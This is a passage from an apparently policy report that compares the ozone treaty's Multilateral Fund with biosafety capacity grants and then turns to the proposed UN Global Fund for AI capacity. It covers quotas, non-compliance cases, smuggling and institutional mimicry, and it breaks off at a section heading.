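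Grants in one country could also cause change in another. An official in Mongolia said in 2001 that the country no longer expected CFC-12 from Russia, one of its two suppliers, because Russian factories had stopped making it. A group of donors, including the GEF, had paid those factories to close. Foreign grants had therefore helped cause a change that might have looked like an ordinary market shift in Mongolia.

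In its first decade, the Fund gave priority to large companies, which were the most likely to have converted without its grants. By 2004, Kelly reported, it still had to reach a "countless number" of small and medium-sized ones. The usual defence of the grants is that small companies could not have afforded to convert, which is plausible because they have to spread the cost of new equipment over fewer products and often find it harder to borrow. This defence therefore applies better to the Fund's later work than to its early successes.

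The case for paying large companies is mainly political. Their governments had to agree to the limits, and India and China had refused to join without the money. Some early grants probably went to companies that could have paid to convert on their own, but the grants helped secure limits that also applied to companies that never received one.

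## Licences, trade bans and the response to missed ozone targets

Only a government can keep a country's total use of a chemical under the treaty limit, although a grant can stop an individual factory from using it. If the country imports its whole supply, the regulator has to work out how much the treaty allows, divide that amount among importers, and stop anything extra at the border.

### From a baseline to a quota

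Every limit is based on a baseline, the country's consumption in years the treaty specifies. Consumption must first stay at or below the baseline (the freeze), then fall in steps by set dates. For HCFCs in developing countries, the baseline is average consumption in 2009 and 2010, and the freeze began in 2013.

The Republic of the Congo has an HCFC baseline of 10.14 weighted tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Its limits are calculated by multiplying this baseline by the percentage allowed. The last column converts each limit into tonnes of HCFC-22 (weight 0.055), assuming that the country imports no other HCFCs.

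| From | Share of baseline allowed | Limit in weighted tonnes | Tonnes of HCFC-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 100% | 10.14 | 184 |
| 2015 | 90% | 9.13 | 166 |
| 2020 | 65% | 6.59 | 120 |
| 2025 | 32.5% | 3.30 | 60 |
| 2030 | 2.5% on average, for servicing only | 0.25 | 5 |

An ozone unit would normally turn the 60 tonnes into a national quota, perhaps slightly lower to leave a margin, and divide it among companies according to their past imports. A company with 40 percent of the market might get 24 tonnes. It would then need a licence for each shipment. Customs officers would check the cylinders against the licence, and the unit would deduct the shipment from the company's quota.

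Congo reported 3.58 weighted tonnes for 2025. This exceeded the limit by about five unweighted tonnes of HCFC-22, which would fill fewer than 400 of the cylinders that repair technicians usually buy. By late August 2026, Congo had not explained the excess.

Licences alone let a government count imports, but limiting them takes a quota. The Parties agreed to require licensing in 1997, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) shows that by July 2026, 167 of the 173 Parties that had ratified the Kigali Amendment had reported a licensing system for HFCs.

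The Parties credit licensing with much of the success in phasing out older chemicals. They may well be right, but a licensing system can exist formally without working well in practice. Mali reported its system in July 2024, with UNEP's help, and parts of it still needed strengthening two years later.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Limits like Congo's give a government a reason to stay out of the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's drafters removed much of the advantage of staying out by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting CFCs to them. Members later also banned imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

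A country with no CFC factory would therefore lose its legal supply as its suppliers joined the treaty. A country with a factory could sell only at home or to other non-members, whose number fell each year. The treaty let non-members keep trading with members only if they respected its limits and reported their data.

Taiwan is not a UN member and cannot join the Montreal Protocol, but it regulates CFCs, HCFCs and other listed chemicals roughly as the treaty requires, to protect its industry from trade barriers.

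The effect of the ban is hard to separate from that of the money. China and India had refused to join without the Multilateral Fund, so the threat of lost trade was apparently not enough to persuade them. Both had home markets large enough to support their own factories. A small importing country had less choice. If it joined, it kept its suppliers, got ten extra years to meet the targets and could ask for funding for an ozone office.

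Every UN member now belongs to the Protocol, and the Secretariat found no trade with non-parties in 2024 or 2025. For HFCs, the ban on trade with non-parties will apply from 2033 to countries that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment. By November 2026, 176 of 198 Parties had ratified it, allAfrica reported, and the other 22 included Algeria, Libya and Sudan. Until the ban starts, countries that have not ratified can buy HFCs abroad without accepting a limit.

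### What happens after a breach

In 1992, the Parties agreed on a procedure for missed targets. By 30 September each year, every government reports what it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. The Secretariat calculates each country's consumption and writes to any government that is over a limit. Some reply with corrected figures, which can end the matter.

Otherwise the case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments. The process is more like a negotiation than a trial. Officials from the country can explain in person, and Committee members leave the room when their own country's case comes up. A government can also report itself, as Israel did in 2025 after relaxing its HCFC limits for military and hospital cooling during a war.

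The Committee usually asks the country for an action plan that sets yearly limits leading back to compliance and the policies to meet them. The full meeting of the Parties then adopts the plan in a formal decision. As long as the country keeps to the plan, the Parties treat it as a member in good standing and the Fund keeps helping, although it may lose part of a grant under a separate agreement with the Fund. If the country falls behind, the Parties can caution it and eventually suspend some of its treaty rights, including the right to trade in the chemical concerned. The Cartagena Protocol's Compliance Committee also asks for action plans, but it has no yearly figure to check them against.

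Libya has been through this procedure several times. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, it had a CFC baseline of 717 weighted tonnes but reported using 985 in both 2000 and 2001, which suggests that the figures were estimates. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/37* records that Libya then exceeded its limit for halons, used in fire extinguishers, in 2003 and 2004, and its limit for the pesticide methyl bromide in 2004.

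Libya later exceeded its limit for HCFCs. It used 144.0 weighted tonnes in 2013, when the limit was 118.38, and 122.4 in 2014, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVII/11*. In 2015 the Parties accepted a plan that gave Libya until 2022 to get back within the treaty's limits. Libya promised to monitor the enforcement of its licences, to ban the purchase of air conditioners containing HCFCs, and to consider banning their import.

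Meanwhile, the treaty's limit for Libya had dropped by 35 percent, to about 77 weighted tonnes by 2022. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), the Parties closed the case in November 2025 after finding that Libya had kept to its plan through years that included a civil war. This was a considerable achievement if the figures are right, but they come from Libya's own reports, and the repeated 985 is a reason for some caution.

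At the same meeting, the Parties suspended a country's treaty privileges for the first time by banning HCFC trade with North Korea. North Korea had exceeded its limits in 2019 and agreed on a plan. It exceeded the plan's consumption limit for 2021 by only 0.03 tonnes, but in 2023 it used 57.76 tonnes against a promised limit of 33.20. It had also ignored three cautions and repeated requests for an explanation.

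North Korea argued that it had promised the cuts expecting to receive equipment and technology, and that UN sanctions had blocked this help. The argument has some merit, since the procedure is supposed to combine pressure with assistance. It is unclear how much effect the penalty had, because no Party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021.

### The record so far

Every Party has reported its data for every year up to 2023, and by August 2026 only Armenia's figures for 2024 were missing. According to the Committee's July report, eight of the 197 countries that had reported for 2024 still appeared to have exceeded a limit on use, Israel and North Korea for HCFCs and the other six for HFCs.

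Under the new HFC limits, most developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2024, with a cut due in 2029, while a second group has until 2028 to freeze, according to Refindustry's *UNEP partners assess Kigali delivery ahead of 2029 HFC cut*. The figures below are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how strongly it warms the climate.

| Country | HFC limit for 2024 | HFC use in 2024 | Position by August 2026 |
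|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | Wanted a higher baseline; still far over in 2025 |
| Cabo Verde | 38,791 | 108,546 | Had not explained |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 25,280 | 45,975 | Under its limit in 2025, with a plan running to 2027 |
| Saint Lucia | 83,735 | 104,747 | Parties had postponed the case because of the pandemic |
| Tajikistan | 424,270 | 456,901 | Had not sent a plan |
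| Guinea | 1,798,954 | 1,836,016 | Under its limit in 2025 |

Most of these limits are very small. The limit for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines equals roughly 18 tonnes of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, so one importer's decision can put the country in breach.

That government had ignored the biosafety committee's letters, but it answered the letter about ozone. It first offered to comply by 2035, which the Parties rejected as far too slow, and then brought the date forward to 2027. In January 2025 it limited imports to about 68 percent below the previous year's consumption. This brought the country well within its limit but left repair businesses short of refrigerant, so the government set a higher quota for 2026. UNEP was helping it write the action plan and an application to the Fund.

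In December 2025, EIA (2025), a group that campaigns against environmental crime, found that 14 of 122 countries had latest HFC figures above their baselines. Several have since left the list by correcting their data. Uganda corrected its 2024 figure from 94,318 tonnes to 35,728, below its limit of 39,432. Eritrea corrected an error of 21 tonnes, which put it four tonnes under its limit. Zambia had counted refrigerant blends twice, once as blends and once as their separate ingredients.

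Most of these corrections are probably genuine, because blends are confusing and many officials were counting HFCs for the first time. But a government has a strong reason to look for such mistakes only when it is over its limit. Nobody knows how many errors remain in the reports of countries that appear to comply.

Baselines have similar problems. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline is average HFC use in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 percent of the HCFC baseline. In Guinea's revised figures, these are 1.78 million and 0.02 million tonnes, for a total of 1.80 million. While revising them, Guinea discovered that its HCFC figures for 2009 and 2010 had been more than twenty times too high. For years, its HCFC limit had been so high that the country could have multiplied its imports without exceeding it.

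The Parties approved baseline changes for Guinea and ten other countries in November 2025, including Nigeria, which raised its HFC figure for 2020 fivefold. A higher baseline lets a country import more at every later step, so the Committee asks for invoices, customs papers or surveys. It found Armenia's evidence insufficient four times. Mali requested an increase of 273.5 percent but supplied only signed statements from importers, and the Committee asked for more evidence. Belize asked to lower its baseline by 67 percent after its ozone unit compared old invoices with its records and found that someone had used the wrong conversion factors.

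Despite these errors, world production and consumption of HFCs seem to be declining. The Ozone Secretariat reports that both peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Government reports would not have revealed the best-known breach of the CFC ban. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but they should leak less over time, so if nobody is making more, its concentration should keep falling at a steady or increasing rate.

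The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012. After that it fell about half as fast, according to measurements at remote stations around the world. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues calculated that annual emissions must have risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, which led them to suspect new production.

Remote stations can detect an increase like this, but by the time the gas reaches them it is too well mixed to trace to an exact source. Rigby and colleagues therefore used two stations nearer the source, on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where readings jump when the wind carries polluted air from an industrial region.

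Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher (give or take 3,000) in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which accounted for roughly half of the global increase. Researchers traced most of eastern China's rise to the area around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

China sent inspectors to more than a thousand companies and reported finding few offenders. It also set up testing laboratories and tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of an insulation company for using several hundred tonnes of CFC-11.

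By then emissions had already fallen. Montzka and colleagues later estimated that global emissions dropped from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019. Researchers using measurements from the Jeju and Hateruma stations estimated eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the increase. The timing suggests that the inspections worked, or that producers stopped once they knew scientists could detect the emissions. Some of the gas is still in foam inside buildings and will leak out for decades.

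The non-compliance procedure played almost no part in the CFC-11 case. It compares a country's reported figure with its limit, and China's reported figure was within its limit. Whoever was making thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 did not appear in any report. Chinese officials may not have known about the hidden plants, in which case they were reporting honestly. The procedure works well when a government knows it has missed a target and admits it. North Korea, for example, lost its trading rights based on figures it had supplied itself.

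Air measurements could not have ended the production on their own either. They showed only a region and an amount, so Chinese officials still had to find the factories. The increase was also traced to eastern China only about six years after it began.

Measurements also show more HFC-23 in the air than governments' reports can explain. Factories produce this very powerful greenhouse gas as a by-product of making HCFC-22. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Parties asked for more scientific analysis in November 2026 and encouraged but did not require countries to share their measurements.

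NRDC, an American environmental group, pointed out in 2024 that several regions still had no monitoring stations. Money is no longer the main obstacle. In 2026 the Fund's Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects and another $1.8 million to keep three other planned stations running. The November talks on new stations stalled over matters such as practical arrangements for host countries. The Parties had also been discussing who could use the data and who would be liable.

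### What the trade records reveal about smuggling

A quota that holds supply below demand raises prices, which makes smuggling more profitable. In the mid-1990s, people commonly described CFCs as the most valuable contraband entering Miami after illegal drugs. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total illegal trade, then or now, because seizure records cover only what customs officers catch.

North Korea reported producing 21.61 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 and consuming 51.43. By the treaty's formula, it must have imported about 30 weighted tonnes more than it exported, equal to more than 500 tonnes of HCFC-22. Yet no Party had reported exporting any HCFCs there since 2021. Either North Korea's figures are wrong or somebody was supplying it with HCFCs without reporting it.

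Importing countries named 71 Parties as sources of the chemicals they bought in 2024, but only 52 reported exporting any. Smuggling is one possible explanation. Another is that some importers named the country that made a cylinder instead of the one that shipped it. Checking would require comparing individual shipments, and the records often lack the detail for that. Exporters gave a destination for 99 percent of what they sold by weight, but importers gave a source for only 72 percent of what they bought.

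The Secretariat offered the 71 Parties the importers' information so that they could check it against their own records. Only 25 asked for it.

Online sales are making imports harder to control at the border. Armenia told the Implementation Committee that it had trouble monitoring online purchases and was trying to deal with unreported imports. A licensing system depends on a fairly small number of known importers, and technicians who order a few cylinders from a foreign website fall outside that group.

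The Multilateral Fund helps governments by paying for customs training, equipment for testing refrigerants and work to prevent illegal HFC trade. The Parties have found it harder to agree on changes to the treaty's own system. In November 2026 they negotiated over better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade, but they could not agree even on a set of voluntary tools for countries, and postponed the matter until 2027.

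## Why the ozone and biosafety results differ

Despite smuggling and hidden factories, the ozone programme has achieved more than the biosafety programme. The table shows how both score on the five tests of a working regulator. Some of the underlying figures include rich countries, so the table probably makes the poorer ones look slightly better than they are.

| Test | Ozone | Biosafety |
|---|---|---|
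| Legal power | Mostly passed: nearly every country reports a licensing system | Partly passed: 43% of reporting countries have full measures, 46% have some |
| Staff and budget | Passed, with outside money | Partly passed: most countries have staff, few have enough money |
| Decisions taken | Passed: governments license imports and report the totals every year | Mostly untested: few countries receive applications |
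| Enforcement | Mostly passed: 8 of 197 countries seemed to be over a limit on use in 2024 | Little evidence either way |
| Survival | Mostly untested: the grants continue | Partly passed: most countries still have staff, but many offices are weak |

Biosafety provides better evidence on whether capacity lasts after outside funding ends. The drafting grants ended in 2007, and most countries still employ someone to work on biosafety, whereas few ozone offices have had to operate without money from the Multilateral Fund.

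The biosafety results are also more typical of environmental treaties than the ozone programme's success. The GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation compared biosafety with other environmental treaties that require national laws. About 30 years after governments adopted CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, only 41 percent of its members fully met its requirements for legislation. Only 52 percent of the members of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste had answered a request to supply or summarise their laws.

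Weak government in general cannot explain the gap, because the same governments took part in both programmes. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines ignored the biosafety committee but answered the ozone committee and cut its imports. Dominica has not sent its last two biosafety reports, yet it has reported its ozone data for every year up to 2023, as has every other Party. Cabo Verde, however, answered neither committee. The comparison is also a little unfair, since an ozone return is mostly a list of quantities and a biosafety law needs a vote in parliament.

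### Money per country

The simplest explanation is that ozone had more money. Dividing each programme's funds by the number of countries and years gives a rough comparison:

| | Biosafety | Ozone, all countries | Ozone, low-volume countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds | $59.4 million committed | $3.90 billion paid out | $350.4 million approved |
| Years | 9 (1997–2005) | 35 (1991–2025) | 35 (1991–2025) |
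| Countries | 142 | 144 | 80–100 (assumed) |
| Per country per year | $46,000 | $774,000 | $100,000–$125,000 |

On average, an ozone country received about 17 times as much money a year as a biosafety country. Counting the biosafety money from 1999, as the GEF's evaluators do in one place, raises the biosafety average to about $60,000 a year and lowers the ratio to 13.

For low-volume-consuming countries, the ratio is only two or three. The number of countries in this group depends on the chemical and the cut-off, but even if all 144 countries had shared the $350.4 million, each would have received about $70,000 a year, still more than the biosafety average.

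Small countries also benefited from shared services. The Multilateral Fund has approved about $427 million that it does not assign to either low-volume or larger consumers, presumably for regional and global work such as UNEP's networks. Divided equally, this money would add about $85,000 a year for each country and bring the ratio for small countries to four or slightly more.

Most of the 17-fold gap comes from paying for factories and chemical plants in larger economies. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the Parties asked the Fund in 1995 to give countries that used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals more training, public awareness work and help with writing rules, and to consider, case by case, grants to refit equipment. This support was fairly close to what the GEF was buying for biosafety. Nearly all of these countries have kept within their limits.

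The yearly grants for running an office were even closer in size. The average biosafety drafting grant of $145,184 lasted about 28 months, so it provided roughly $61,000 a year. Ozone grants for running costs have averaged about $42,000 a year. The biosafety grant also had to pay for consultants and workshops, which ozone offices could often fund from other grants, but a biosafety coordinator was not obviously less well funded than an ozone officer while the grant lasted.

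Larger grants did not reliably close the gap either. The twelve countries with bigger GEF projects received $167,000 to $333,000 a year if the projects ran for the usual three years, more than the direct grants of a typical small ozone country. The evaluators rated six of the twelve and judged progress high in three, medium in one and low in two. The countries that already had experience with LMOs had the best projects, while the others scored mostly low. Six countries is a small sample, but extra money evidently did not make up for a lack of experience within a few years.

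Regional differences in biosafety do not follow the money:

| Region | GEF drafting grant per country | Countries with full measures, fourth reports |
|---|---|---|
| Central and Eastern Europe | $100,000–$200,000 | 81% |
| Asia and the Pacific | $91,500–$203,000 | 63% |
| Africa | $118,000–$220,000 | 30% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $91,800–$200,000 | 8% |

The minimum and maximum grants were highest in Africa, but a much smaller share of countries there have full measures than in Central and Eastern Europe. The shares include a few countries that received no grant, and African governments may have needed more because they started with less. Still, the grant ranges in the table don't predict the shares of countries with full measures.

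The choice of funder does not explain the gap either, because the GEF also paid for ozone work in former communist countries, where GEF (2010) judged the phase-out a success. Money explains why India and China joined the ozone treaty, and probably why many of their factories converted when they did. But it is a weak explanation for why ozone and biosafety results differ in small importing countries.

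### How long the money lasted

The GEF's evaluators thought some countries could put their biosafety frameworks into practice within three to five years, while others might need ten or more. The drafting project had allowed eighteen months. The evaluators also warned that a gap between this grant and the next could disrupt the national agencies' work.

The ozone programme has never had a gap like that. According to the *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026) from TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, donors refilled the Multilateral Fund eleven times between 1994 and 2024, and its three-year budget never fell below $450 million. In 2025 the fund was still approving projects for 101 countries.

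The Central Asian ozone units also support this explanation, since they lost equipment, records and contacts when their grants lapsed. But steady funding helps only if the staff have cases to work on. In India, companies and researchers submitted fewer than ten applications involving LMOs in 2003, 30 in 2004, and well over 200 in the first part of 2005, so Indian assessors had plenty of practice. Namibia's inspectors would still have had no cases if grants had kept them employed for another ten years.

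An ozone officer always has work because refrigerant leaks and people import more. Long funding may have worked well for ozone partly because the office had regular work, and the same funding might have achieved less in biosafety.

### A target that anyone can check

Developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs by July 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010. If an ozone office failed to control imports, its government's next report would normally reveal the problem, and the Fund could withhold money.

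In biosafety, it was hard to tell whether an office worked, even from the official reviews. The Parties' plan for 2011 to 2020 included an indicator for "functional administrative arrangements", but the secretariat acknowledged in CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020) that none of the questions sent to governments directly addressed whether the arrangements functioned. The questions covered staff, budgets and institutional capacity instead.

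A numerical limit also makes the regulator's job simpler. If a country has imported 58 tonnes against a quota of 60, its ozone officer knows that another shipment of five tonnes would exceed the quota. A biosafety officer reviewing a feeding trial on ladybirds has to judge whether the trial was large enough, and competent people may disagree about that.

But a numerical limit is not enough by itself. Canada accepted a binding limit on greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol, was far above it by 2011, and announced that it would withdraw. EIA (2026) listed five developing countries that had reported using more HFCs than their baselines allowed. Three of them, Albania, Armenia and Mongolia, had access to money and already had plans with the Fund for cutting HFCs. Albania was 74 percent over its baseline.

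The number also makes ozone look better in this comparison, because biosafety offices may do useful work that nobody counts, such as persuading a company to withdraw a weak application.

### Substitutes, producers and trade

Ozone officials could restrict CFCs without depriving people of refrigerators, because manufacturers could use substitutes. This made a strict limit much easier to accept. People smuggled CFCs for uses where substitutes cost more, which also suggests that acceptance depended on having affordable substitutes.

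The explanation does not fit biosafety neatly. Under the Cartagena Protocol, governments are expected to judge each modified organism, not to replace modified seed with ordinary seed. Ordinary seed is an obvious and cheap substitute, which makes it easier to refuse a modified organism, but it does not help an official decide whether refusing is right.

Modified seed is also harder to control through its suppliers than refrigerant is. A repair shop that uses up its refrigerant has to buy another cylinder, but a farmer can often save modified seed and sell some to a neighbour, so the seed can keep spreading after the original supplier stops. This matters more than the number of producers, which does not explain the different results because a handful of companies also dominated the market for modified seed. Still, it helped the ozone effort that few countries made the chemicals. In its funding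 estimates for HFC production, TEAP considered only two developing countries, China and India, so the Fund can influence most of the developing world's supply by dealing with two governments.

Having few producers does not guarantee control over the chemicals either. EIA (2025) found that developing countries produced more HCFCs than they consumed in every year from 2014 to 2024. The excess totalled 19,976 weighted tonnes, about eighteen months of their current use. Exports to rich countries and growing stockpiles could account for part of it, but some could have entered illegal trade.

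The Cartagena Protocol has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, stayed out of it for at least its first two decades. A government without a working biosafety office could keep importing their grain.

Experience with CITES suggests that a trade ban may have limited effect by itself. Its members can recommend suspending trade with a country that lacks the required wildlife laws, but most members' laws still fell short in 2004. The prospect of joining the European Union was a much stronger incentive to pass biosafety rules, though the candidate countries also had more experienced administrations than most countries in the GEF's programme.

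### The dispute over GM crops

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The evidence soon became much stronger, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would stop producing them. After that, governments argued mainly about dates and money. They could not agree whether GM crops posed a special hazard that needed regulating.

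The exporting countries argued that a crop that had passed a safety review at home was no more dangerous than an ordinary one, and that further rules would obstruct trade without making anyone safer. In the treaty negotiations they opposed putting grain shipments through the full approval procedure, and the treaty gave grain a lighter one. Many European governments thought regulators should be able to act before anyone had proved harm. European officials had wrongly reassured people about beef during the recent "mad cow" crisis, so the public had little patience for further assurances about food.

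The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Three years later, a panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

Seed companies said their crops reduced insecticide use and raised yields. They also complained that slow, unpredictable rules kept out useful products, including some from public laboratories that could not afford years of paperwork. Campaigners objected that companies ran most of the safety studies themselves, that patents made farmers dependent on their suppliers, and that nobody could recall a gene once it had spread.

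Large scientific reviews have since found no evidence that approved GM foods are riskier to eat than comparable conventional ones, so the exporters had the better case on food safety. The campaigners' other concerns are harder to dismiss. Insects and weeds have developed resistance in several countries, and who should control seed is a political question that safety tests cannot answer.

African governments had reasons to listen to both sides. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid in 2002, during a severe food shortage. Its government was unsure about the health effects and feared that modified maize would spread into local fields and damage farm exports to Europe. Some neighbouring countries accepted the maize on condition that it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant it. Supporters of the technology thought Zambia was letting people go hungry because of European anxieties. The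 government's defenders replied that a famine was a bad time to make a possibly irreversible decision about seed.

The two sides also promoted different kinds of law. In 2001 experts working for the Organisation of African Unity completed a model law that required labelling and made developers liable for harm even when they were not at fault. The US aid agency paid for advisers who helped governments, including Kenya's and Uganda's, write rules under which companies and researchers could get approvals. Ethiopia, whose chief negotiator had led the African group in the treaty talks, passed a very strict law in 2009, relaxed it in 2015 and approved insect-resistant cotton in 2018. The liability rules in Uganda's second bill were closer to the African model law than to the American approach.

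UNEP's biosafety staff had to work with governments on both sides of the debate over GM crops, so they avoided taking positions on the technology. Critics and supporters of GM crops both accused them of bias, often over the same workshops or parts of the toolkit. The GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation took this as a sign that UNEP had been balanced. It may have been, but complaints from both sides do not prove it. Staying neutral also made it hard for UNEP to advise governments on how much risk to accept, which they needed to decide.

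The dispute also affected drafting inside countries. Some members of national committees had such fixed positions that they were hard to work with. Donors rarely coordinated their projects, which the evaluators attributed partly to donors' differing policies and to special interests.

Political disagreement helps explain Kenya's import ban and Uganda's unsigned bills, but not the lack of a law in Barbados, where there was no comparable public argument.

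### Institutions with the right form and no function

Another explanation, from research on foreign aid, is that programmes like the GEF's reward governments for looking capable. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) described two ways reform can fail while appearing to succeed. In "isomorphic mimicry", an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one elsewhere, which hides its failure to do the job. In "premature load bearing", outsiders give a new organisation more work than it can handle, which stops it from learning to do simpler work well.

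Foreign donors spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail in Solomon Islands. In its first year the courthouse was used only twice, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique adopted budget laws and systems that scored better than those of nearly every other African country. It averaged a B for its written rules but a C for how officials put them into practice, and officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

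Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long weak states would take to reach Singapore's level of capability. On a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore), Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. If it started at 1, it gained 0.025 points a year, and at that pace it would need another 300 years to reach 10. For the fifteen weakest countries, the average across three such scales was 672 years.

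These figures support the claim that progress is often very slow, but the estimated number of centuries is unreliable. The scores are experts' opinions, and the calculation assumes that a country progresses at a constant rate. Haiti's result is 583 years on one scale and 4,080 on another.

In *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, Buntaine, Parks and Buch (2017) studied World Bank lending for the environment and natural resources. They found that when money depends on meeting targets, governments tend to choose easy targets for how an institution is organised rather than for whether it solves a problem. Brookings' *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions*, by one of the three researchers, gives the example of governments that appoint nominally independent judges while quietly tolerating interference in their work.

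Much of the biosafety programme fits this account. The GEF's evaluators warned that some of the draft laws would produce only "paper compliance" if parliaments passed them without more expert help. Yet they credited 93 percent of the treaty's developing-country members with at least some progress. A country qualified if it had an agency, a coordinator and a committee and was clearly moving forward. Tavoria, the invented country, would have qualified easily even though its nine ministries never answered the seed company.

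The ozone results are a problem for the theory. The Multilateral Fund also spread one form of institution across the developing world, with nearly every country acquiring an ozone unit and a licensing system, yet most of them worked. Pritchett and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that copying is sensible when a problem has a universal technical solution, such as a vaccine, but fails when officials must use judgement in many individual cases. Assessing a crop requires more of that judgement than replacing a refrigerant does. The Fund also checked how much of a chemical each country used, so a government could not earn every payment just by opening an office.

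This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any copied institution that fails can be called mimicry and any that works can be explained by saying the problem was technical. Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), a review of an earlier paper by the same researchers, strongly recommended that paper to people working on governance but said that it "isn't perfect".

A copied institution may also start working later. Kenya's biosafety authority was nine years old when the country approved insect-resistant cotton, and for much of that time an evaluator could have called it a façade. The book chapter *Looking Like a State* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) returned to the appeal of mimicry, but an evaluator can't tell from a single visit whether an institution is empty or slow to start.

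### What two cases can support

Compared with the biosafety programme, the ozone programme had more money, longer funding, a clearer target, cheaper substitutes, fewer producing countries, stronger trade penalties and broader agreement about the hazard. A comparison of only two treaties cannot show which of these factors, alone or in combination, caused the different results. Differences within each programme narrow the possible explanations somewhat.

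The best-supported explanation for small importing states is that ozone work came with a yearly duty that outsiders could check, and with money that lasted as long as the duty. This is consistent with both the governments that did their ozone work but neglected biosafety and the decline of the Central Asian units. The evidence cannot show whether the duty or the steady money mattered more, because small ozone offices nearly always had both.

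Payment mattered more for large producers such as India and China, and cheap substitutes probably kept the cost low enough for donors to pay. Political agreement mattered most where farmers, companies and campaigners had competing interests, as in Kenya and Uganda. The evidence that trade penalties mattered is weaker, because every group of countries that faced the ban was also offered money or extra time.

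The causes also depended on one another. The Fund could withhold money for a missed target only because the treaty set numerical targets, and governments accepted those targets partly because substitutes were available and somebody else would pay. Adding a numerical target to the biosafety treaty, or doubling its grants, might therefore have changed little.

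## What current AI capacity programmes pay for

No worldwide treaty requires governments to regulate AI, so no poorer state can ask donors to cover the cost of complying with one. Money for AI capacity comes from voluntary programmes. Most are only a few years old, and most aim mainly to help countries use AI.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The United Nations has made the most ambitious proposal. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", and the General Assembly asked for ways to fund capacity building. The Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion.

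The document sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and internet connections, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy to those that develop leading models. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. The fund would spend two to four years helping a group of countries move from the bottom tier to the next, and could close once it had met its goals.

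Each country would get a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and reusable models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries' work. The document says this should give legislators and regulators the knowledge to write good laws. It also mentions "safe experimentation", but does not list testing AI systems for serious risks as a separate item.

The sums would be large by the standards of the ozone and biosafety programmes. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Splitting $1 billion to $3 billion equally among them over four years would give each country about $2.7 million to $8.2 million a year. A small country in the ozone programme has received $100,000 to $125,000 a year in direct grants. Most of the AI money would presumably go to computers, connections and training, but even 5 percent of $2.7 million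 would be more than twice the minimum grant for an ozone office.

All of the money would come from voluntary donations. One suggestion is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion in transactions. The UN cites the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments such as France's made airlines collect that charge, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time.

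Another suggestion is to copy the bonds that paid for vaccines. Donor governments made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine programme could spend the proceeds immediately. Such bonds make money available sooner, but donors still have to pledge it.

The UN also proposes paying countries for results, as the Multilateral Fund does. Its example milestones, from a related plan to cancel debts, are a minimum amount of computing equipment, a set number of trained professionals and a national AI strategy. A government could reach all three without anyone checking an AI system, much as the invented country of Tavoria earned its good marks on biosafety.

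### What happened to the fund

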